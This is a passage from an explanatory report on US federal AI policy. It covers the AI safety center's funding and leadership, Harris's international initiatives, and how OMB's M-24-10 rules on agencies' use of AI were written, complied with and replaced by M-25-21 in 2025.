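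The center is poorly funded and its leadership has been unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, PYMNTS reported that July in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

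Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political aides could soften unwelcome findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

The same report stated that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The halt was either partial or temporary. NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released on 14 August, and on 24 November the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The draft covers testing methods, but outsiders would need published results on particular American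 models to judge whether those models are safe.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text calls the center the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake the center by announcement, as Lutnick did.

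### The declaration on military AI

The United States had issued its Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Countries that endorse it accept that military AI must comply with the laws of war, and that they should train the people who use it, test it rigorously, review its legality and build in safeguards. The declaration sets norms but does not provide for inspections or penalties.

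In London, Harris announced that 30 countries had joined. The White House fact sheet for the trip lists 31, not counting the United States. Harris repeated "thirty" the next day, so she was probably using a slightly older count or rounding. The list did not include China or Russia, the countries that most worried the United States.

More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The Trump administration has shown less interest in such commitments, and in February 2026 it declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI that about 35 countries supported at a summit in Spain. That refusal did not withdraw the United States from the 2023 declaration, but it makes it unlikely that the United States will campaign for more signatures.

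### The foundations' $200 million

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla and Open Society, committed more than $200 million in response to what Harris described as "my call". They gave five aims for the money:

- protecting democracy and rights
- driving AI innovation in the public interest
- helping workers through the changes AI brings
- making AI more transparent and accountable
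- supporting international rules and norms

The foundations' money was private, and Harris had no control over it. Her role was to ask for it and give the foundations a public platform. The White House gave no timetable and did not separate new money from grants the foundations had already planned, so it is hard to tell how much additional spending she prompted.

The nearest thing to a successor is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program that ten foundations launched in October 2025. Six of them had been part of the London group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The overlap suggests that the cooperation lasted, though foundations with a long interest in technology and democracy might well have worked together without Harris.

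The White House also announced three smaller initiatives. It planned an online hackathon to build tools that block scam calls made with AI-generated voices, called for international standards for labeling real government content and AI-made content, and proposed a pledge on responsible government use of AI with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition. OMB released its draft rules for federal agencies the same day.

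### The Seoul summit of May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the follow-up to the Bletchley summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Harris's role there is much less documented than her two days in England. The Washington Times (2024) reported that she represented the United States but did not describe how she took part. The leaders met by video link, so she presumably joined remotely.

The leaders agreed to expand the number of AI safety institutes and cooperate more closely. Separately, 16 companies promised to publish plans for measuring and reducing the risks of their models. None of these commitments was binding, and Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times that voluntary pledges would not solve "a problem as enormous as this one". One of the 16 companies was China's Zhipu AI, which has since renamed itself Z.ai. The American center now evaluates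 its models.

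## The March 2024 rules for federal agencies' use of AI

On 28 March 2024, Harris announced the Office of Management and Budget's first government-wide policy on the risks of federal agencies' use of AI. The office had published a draft on the day of her London speech. Unlike the other London initiatives, the policy could require officials to switch off an AI system.

### From draft to final policy

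OMB received 208 written comments between 2 November and 5 December 2023 and explained its response in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). After many commenters called the proposed deadline too tight, OMB moved it from 1 August to 1 December 2024. It also required agencies to publish a summary of every waiver and added more uses of facial recognition to its list of risky uses. It refused to ban any use outright, though commenters had asked for bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition.

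The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was a memorandum numbered M-24-10. OMB Director Shalanda Young signed it under Executive Order 14110 and two earlier acts of Congress, and it does not mention Harris.

There is little evidence that Harris shaped the content of the rules. On her press call, which the White House transcribed, she said "President Biden and I are requiring" agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI systems. She said computer scientists, civil rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders had been consulted, but she did not claim any provision as her own. Some of the rules address concerns she had heard at her July 2023 meeting, such as biased hiring tools, but OMB could have found the same concerns in many other places.

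### How the rules worked

The strictest rules applied to two classes of AI:

- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or serves as "a principal basis" for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
- **Rights-impacting AI** serves as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organization, with a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services.

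OMB listed 14 groups of purposes for each class, from controlling electrical grids to screening job applicants, and presumed that any AI used for those purposes belonged in that class. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system only with a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for both classes of AI. Before using a system, they had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Once it was running, they had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, deal with new ones, train its operators, decide which actions needed extra human oversight and describe the system publicly in plain language.

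Rights-impacting AI required six more practices:

- testing for discrimination and reducing it
- consulting the communities affected
- monitoring for discrimination after launch
- notifying people when the AI led to a decision against them
- giving them a human review and, where appropriate, a remedy
- letting them choose a human alternative

OMB softened several of these with phrases such as "where practicable". For the last one, the White House fact sheet gave the example of travelers at airport security, who could decline facial recognition without losing their place in line.

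An agency that had not put the practices in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it received an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant a non-renewable extension of up to a year for a particular use. The agency's own chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers had no fixed end date, but the officer had to recertify them every year.

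The memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI. Basic and applied research was also exempt, unless its purpose was to build a tool for the agency. OMB declined to extend the rules to federally funded state and local programs. The memorandum created no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system would have to sue under other laws.

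### Harris's three requirements

Harris told reporters that the policy contained "three new binding requirements". All three were binding, but she made them sound newer and broader than they were.

She said agencies would have to verify that their AI tools "do not endanger the rights and safety of the American people". OMB required such checks only for the two classes above. Its standard was also lower, because an agency could use a tool with known risks if the benefits meaningfully outweighed them.

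Agencies already had to publish a yearly list of their AI systems. Trump first ordered these lists in December 2020, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) notes, and Congress later made them a legal requirement. OMB added a requirement that agencies mark the uses that affected rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department had to report only totals, and intelligence agencies were exempt.

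Her last requirement was that every agency appoint a chief AI officer. Biden had already ordered this in Executive Order 14110, and OMB now set the officers' rank and duties and gave agencies 60 days to fill the post. Agencies could choose an existing official with significant AI expertise, such as the chief information officer. The 24 largest agencies also needed a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary and meeting at least twice a year. Four, including Defense and Veterans Affairs (VA), had a board by the day of the announcement.

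### The veterans' hospital example

Harris illustrated the rules with the example of a VA hospital that wants to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients. She said the department "would first have to demonstrate that AI does not produce racially biased diagnoses".

"Providing medical diagnoses" is on both of OMB's lists, so all 15 practices would normally apply. But the department's chief AI officer could argue that the doctor's judgment, rather than the tool's output, was the principal basis for each diagnosis. If a risk assessment supported that argument, the hospital would not have to follow any of the practices.

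If they did apply, the department would have to record what the tool was for, what benefit it expected and whether the training data represented the patients the tool would serve. It would then have to test the tool in realistic conditions and compare its performance across demographic groups. Suppose the tool found 90% of tumors in white patients but 80% in Black patients. OMB required agencies to look for "significant disparities" but set no numerical threshold, so the department would have to decide whether a gap of ten percentage points was significant, and it would be hard to defend deciding that it was not.

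The chief AI officer, an oversight board or another office with testing duties would review the results. The independent reviewer could not have been directly involved in developing the tool. OMB did not approve individual tools.

The department would have to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the tool for decisions. On 1 December, it would have to stop using any tool that did not meet the requirements, unless the tool had an extension or a waiver.

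Harris was therefore right that the hospital would have to test for racial bias before using the tool, but she overstated what it would have to prove. OMB required agencies to look for disparities and reduce harmful ones, not to show that a tool was free of bias. After some commenters objected to collecting more demographic data, OMB also focused the requirement on data agencies could readily get, so a hospital with poor records on race might miss a disparity. In its fact sheet, the White House more cautiously said that a human would verify diagnostic tools' results and that the process would avoid disparities in access to care.

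### Results at the first deadline

By 16 December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses of AI, according to Nextgov/FCW. They classed 227 of these as affecting rights or safety, most of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

OMB gave extensions to 206 of the 227, or 91%, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Therefore, at most 21 could have met every requirement on time. The council's summary does not give a total for waivers.

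The agencies had made more progress toward compliance than the number of extensions suggests. They had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that affected rights or safety and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. A system missing just one required practice needed an extension, so many of the systems with extensions were probably close to complying. When deciding whether to grant an extension, OMB also considered whether shutting the system down would interrupt critical services.

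OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* shows that late submissions had raised the totals to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January 2025, including 351 that affected rights or safety. The 206 extensions are from the December count, so they can't be compared directly with the January figures.

The rules did more for transparency. Before M-24-10, an audit by GAO, Congress's auditor, told 15 agencies to correct their lists of AI uses or add missing information. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) described the expanded reporting at the end of 2024 as "a major leap in government transparency".

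### Too loose or too strict

Some commenters on the draft thought chief AI officers had too much freedom to waive the rules. They suggested time limits, regular reviews or no waivers at all. OMB responded by requiring public summaries and yearly recertification of waivers. That made waivers easier to scrutinize but left a conflict of interest, because the officer who granted them was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

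Others feared that agencies would label police or immigration tools as national security systems to escape the rules. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 required it to exempt national security systems and that federal law limits which systems qualify. It also rejected a proposal to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, saying it had other ways to oversee the agencies.

Companies and agencies worried instead that the rules would be too much work. Some commenters said that documenting all the data behind a large model was infeasible and could expose trade secrets. OMB kept the requirement because flawed training data affects how a system performs, but it agreed to accept "sufficient descriptive information" from the supplier when an agency could not get the data. When one commenter doubted that OMB could legally order agencies to stop using AI, OMB cited the two acts of Congress.

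Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer in the Trump administration, later said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). Agencies reported many more uses of AI at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, so the rules didn't stop adoption, though they may have slowed it. Agencies struggled to meet the requirements in eight months, which gives the complaint about bureaucracy some support, but OMB granted extensions that let almost all of the riskiest systems keep running.

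### The replacement memorandum of April 2025

When Trump revoked the executive order behind M-24-10 in January 2025, he "did not address the agency actions taken under the order", according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The memorandum stayed in effect until 3 April, when OMB Director Russell Vought replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

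| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses under the strictest rules | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Bias | Separate comparison of demographic groups | No separate comparison; impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Notice of a decision against someone | Required for rights-impacting AI | No such requirement |
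| Human alternative | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | No general requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI | Required when appropriate |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Vought kept the chief AI officers, governance boards, yearly inventories and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems. He also kept the two grounds for waivers and the exemptions for national security and research. But the list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes protecting elections, detecting emotions or making recommendations about child custody. Those uses can still count as high-impact if they meet the general definition.

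Taking a system off the list also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do it, after a risk assessment. Now another "appropriate agency official" can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing.

Patient diagnosis is still on the list, so Harris's hospital would still have to test its tool first, assess the effects on civil rights and plan how to deal with any unlawful discrimination. Vought also added a useful safeguard by requiring a named official to sign to accept the risk. But the department no longer has an explicit duty to compare the tool's accuracy across racial groups, which was the point of Harris's example. A careless hospital could therefore skip the comparison more easily, though a careful one would still make it because discrimination is hard to find otherwise.

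### Compliance in 2026

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 445 were high-impact, including 215 at the VA. The article gives the growth as 105%, based on the incomplete count of December 2024. Compared with the later total of 2,133, the increase was nearly 70%, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports.

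Even 70% probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to certify many everyday commercial products in bulk instead of listing each use, though they still had to list high-impact uses individually.

The share of uses in the strictly regulated class fell from about 16% to 12%. NASA's research projects account for part of the drop. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Agencies also decided that 110 uses on OMB's list were not high-impact, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies,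 said it could serve as a loophole, because officials usually combine a system's output with their own judgment. The criticism is fair, but M-24-10 contained the same phrase, so the hospital in Harris's example could also have used it in 2024.

When the new deadline passed in April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. It reported mixed results in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

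- The VA said it had complied and filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help with colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short.
- NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
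- The Energy Department relabeled two systems, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.
- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop.

Homeland Security's silence matters most for civil rights because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse for missing a deadline set a year earlier.

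Waivers, which had worried many commenters in 2023, were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers because they could relabel a system instead.

These findings come from agencies' own inventories and statements, which show whether an agency says it did a test but not whether the test was adequate. Friedler also noted that the VA had published less detail about its safeguards than the year before. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) contrasts American disclosure with a 2016 French law that requires the government to notify people when it uses an algorithm to automate a decision about them and lets them appeal to a human. M-24-10 had brought US rules somewhat closer to that standard, but M-25-21 reversed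 some of that progress by dropping the duty to notify.

The rules may be narrowing further in practice. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening." But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).
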